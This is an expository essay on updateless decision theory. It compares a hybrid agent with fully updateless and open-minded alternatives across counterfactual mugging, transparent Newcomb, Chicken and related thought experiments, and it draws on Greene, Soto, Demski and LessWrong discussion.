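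A thought experiment from LessWrong tests how firmly people hold the principle. Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the *same* coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week instead. After ten years, a fully updateless agent has handed over $52,000 because of a toss it knows landed tails. Judged from before the toss, this policy is worth more than $2.5 million. Some readers saw nothing new here, since it amounts to one mugging with higher stakes. Others may find the heads world less relevant every week.

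The principle also gives one moment in an agent's life authority over all later ones. A commenter under DiGiovanni's post asked why a person's present self should get to lock itself in forever, and whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have had that power. A defender can reply that a sensible ten-year-old would choose a policy that lets later choices depend on later learning, but the child's credences would still determine how much each possible future counts.

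### Which agents end up rich

Greene tries to justify judging whole decision theories by their results. On this success-first approach, a decision theorist, like a scientist testing a drug, has to choose what to vary in the experiment. If the experiment varies *acts* and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If it varies *decision theories*, the agents whose theory prescribes leaving the $1,000 usually get the million.

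Greene varies theories on the grounds that rationality should not be a handicap. Among agents with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the most rational should tend to do best. Greene excludes experiments that reward or punish agents for the theory they use. Transparent Newcomb is allowed, because the predictor rewards a predicted choice however the agent arrives at it. People who take both boxes therefore cannot explain why they end up with less money by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality.

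The result in counterfactual mugging depends on whose winnings one counts. The next table assumes a perfect Omega and a predictor that is right 99% of the time about how the agent responds to a full box.

| Whose winnings to average | Transparent Newcomb: leave the thousand / take both | Counterfactual mugging: pay / refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who might play, judged beforehand | $990,010 / $11,000 | $4,950 / $0 |
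| Everyone who does play, if one coin settles every mugging and lands tails | $990,010 / $11,000 | −$100 / $0 |
| Only those who see a full box or hear "tails" | $1,000,000 / $1,001,000 | −$100 / $0 |

The traditional taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" applies to the hybrid in transparent Newcomb, because agents that leave the thousand are richer on average. In the middle row's version of counterfactual mugging, nobody receives the $10,000, so an agent that pays ends up $100 poorer than the hybrid. The taunt applies there only if riches in a world that never existed count as success.

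Greene's method is to imagine repeated trials in which the chances match the agent's credences, but this does not settle which riches count. If the trials use the credences of an agent that has heard "tails", every coin lands tails and agents that refuse to pay end up richer. Greene recommends starting the trials when the agent could first adopt a decision theory. That is usually before the toss, in which case agents that pay end up richer. But if the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, Greene says, the experiment tests whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's rationality.

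The hybrid's evidential half may also fail one of Greene's tests. In it, Susan believes that a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Greene argues that she should smoke, since neither her choice nor her decision theory affects the lesion. An evidential reasoner may refrain, because smoking is a sign of the lesion. This objection would apply equally to a fully updateless evidential agent.

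*How to not do decision theory backwards* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that performance can't decide between decision theories, because they disagree about what it means to perform well under uncertainty. It also argues that a strong intuition about what to do in a particular case is not a reason to do it, though it may help someone find one. If so, we can't reject the hybrid because it seems obvious that one should leave the thousand, or accept it because it seems obvious that one shouldn't pay for a world that doesn't exist. Someone who designed the hybrid just to get its verdicts in the Dutch book and counterfactual mugging would be working backwards.

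### What full updatelessness costs

If instability is a fault, the obvious remedy is full updatelessness, but Soto argues that this involves a trade-off. An agent whose action depends on a fact can respond well to that fact, but others can exploit the response.

The game of Chicken illustrates both sides. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does can avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this will drive straight. A driver who commits to going straight may frighten the opponent into swerving, but if both commit, they crash. Since even thinking about the opponent might persuade a driver to yield, each has a reason to commit early, while knowing very little. This is called a *commitment race*.

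Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent does not refuse to learn or fear information. It learns freely and responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted, so it has no need to stay ignorant unless someone specifically punishes learning. Soto agreed, and said the difficulty is deciding beforehand which facts a later action should depend on. Different priors will give different answers, so two updateless agents can still make incompatible commitments. An agent also cannot learn everything first and then choose what to ignore, because that choice would depend on what it had learned.

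A prior can also commit an agent to strange behaviour. Suppose an agent starts out giving a 10% chance to living on a distant planet whose inhabitants pay $20,000 to anyone who would burn $1,000 on Earth. In expectation, burning the money gains $2,000 on that planet and costs $900 on Earth. A fully updateless agent burns the $1,000 even though it can see that it is on Earth. The hybrid rules out the other planet and keeps its money. One reply is that other strange worlds would punish the same behaviour, so the effects might cancel out, but they need not cancel exactly.

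Soto notes that many partly updateless theories lie between the extremes, and that they do not form a single scale from less to more updateless. The hybrid is one, but a commenter preferred another, which updates on the results of calculations but not on observations. An agent following it would pay in a mugging that depended on a coin toss, but not in one that depended on a digit of pi it had already worked out. This theory never discourages thinking, and the commenter was willing to lose some value in exchange, adding that the agent could make commitments where necessary. Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation. The hybrid faces a similar difficulty in separating facts about location from facts about the world.

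Mathematical coins cause trouble even when the agent has not worked out the answer. A comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness* describes an agent that can find only short proofs, a predictor that can find longer ones, and a mathematical coin whose value takes an even longer proof. The agent pays, but only because it can't tell what would happen if it refused. It can't prove that the coin is hard, so it can't rule out that the predictor already knows the answer and would reward everyone. Demski suggested that the agent could guess from experience that the coin is hard. But it would also need to know how Omega picked the question. If Omega searches for complicated statements that are false, and pays only if they are true, an agent that always pays will always lose.

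Demski concludes that the right theory may have to be reflectively consistent without being fully updateless in gambles like counterfactual mugging. If that is impossible, researchers may have to give up reflective consistency and get its benefits another way. Instability is therefore a weaker objection to the hybrid's treatment of mathematical facts, since nobody has a satisfactory stable alternative.

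### Revising the prior without conditioning

An agent that fixes its policy early may also not have thought of every possibility yet. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin describe Alice, who plays Chicken against a perfect predictor that moves first. If she would always go straight, the predictor swerves and she scores 0. If she would swerve on seeing the predictor go straight, it goes straight and she scores −1. A crash scores −10. She therefore commits to going straight.

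The predictor goes straight anyway. It now occurs to Alice for the first time that some predictors are crazy and never swerve. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores this thought and keeps its commitment. An *open-minded* one asks what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the start, and which policy would then have been best. If Alice's answer is 1/2, always going straight is worth −5 and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves. She would go straight only if her answer were below 1/10. The hybrid would swerve whatever the probability, because it takes the predictor's move as given.

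Open-mindedness can also leave an agent open to exploitation. A perfectly sane predictor can go straight on purpose, so that Alice thinks of crazy predictors and yields. She could refuse to reconsider whenever reconsidering would let someone exploit her, but then she would crash into the crazy ones. In general, no agent can both follow the best policy according to its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. Macé and colleagues prefer that the agent follow the best policy.

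Alice could also have reserved some probability for possibilities she had not thought of. In the LessWrong discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, one commenter accepts that this could prevent some bad commitments, but points out that she would still have to decide what to do when she thought of a specific new possibility.

An open-minded agent still pays Omega, but it may not be reflectively stable. Macé and colleagues think it might want to become closed-minded if revising its prior took too much computation, if it expected to form beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse, or if others treated closed-minded agents better. Anyone who rejects the hybrid only because it is unstable might have to reject the open-minded agent too.

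### Three options for someone who likes the hybrid

Someone who likes the hybrid agent can keep it and add commitments, let it rewrite itself, or build a fully updateless agent from the start.

| Option | Counterfactual mugging | Transparent Newcomb, response to a full box checked |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the hybrid and add commitments | Pays only if it foresaw the game and bound itself before learning the result | Leaves the thousand only if it foresaw the game and bound itself before seeing the box |
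| Let the hybrid rewrite itself | Pays unless it already knew the result when it rewrote itself | Leaves the thousand unless it had already seen the box |
| Start fully updateless | Always pays | Always leaves the thousand |

When the hybrid has no commitment, it gives up $4,950 in ex ante value in counterfactual mugging and $979,010 in transparent Newcomb. In return, it never hands over $100 after tails or declines the $1,000 it can see.

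Adding commitments one at a time can be expensive. Suppose the hybrid foresees ten separate muggings, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and each commitment costs $6. Each commitment is worth $4.95, so the hybrid buys none. Suppose a complete rewrite also costs $6. It is worth $49.50 across the ten muggings, and it also covers games the hybrid has not foreseen.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes a blanket commitment to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The post separates which commitments to make from which acts are rational, so a defender of the hybrid could call payment irrational and still pay. But the commitment changes nothing unless it really binds, in which case it amounts to a rewrite. The post argues that people can bind themselves by deciding to, as when someone resolves to get up early and then does,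 but it acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work in life-and-death cases.

The blanket commitment is also ambiguous about whether it covers a coin the hybrid has already seen land tails. The hybrid would exclude such coins, as it does when it writes its own successor, so it would not choose to act as if it had been fully updateless from the start. Choosing to act that way makes sense for someone designing a new agent, or for someone who thinks the agent should keep using its original prior to make decisions.

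All three options can lead to terrible results in rare cases. The post adapts an example from the philosopher William MacAskill in which you must take one of two transparent boxes. The right box sprays your home with glitter that takes hours to clean up. The left box contains a bomb if a predictor expected you to take the right box on seeing a bomb, and is otherwise empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. You see a bomb in the left box.

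A hybrid with no commitment covering the game takes the right box and does the cleaning. A fully updateless agent takes the left box and burns to death, unless it considers that death at least about a trillion trillion times worse than the cleaning. Its policy almost always saves it the cleaning, and it burns only because the predictor made a very unlikely mistake. A hybrid that rewrote itself before seeing the bomb, or that foresaw the game and bound itself in advance, would choose the same way as the fully updateless agent.
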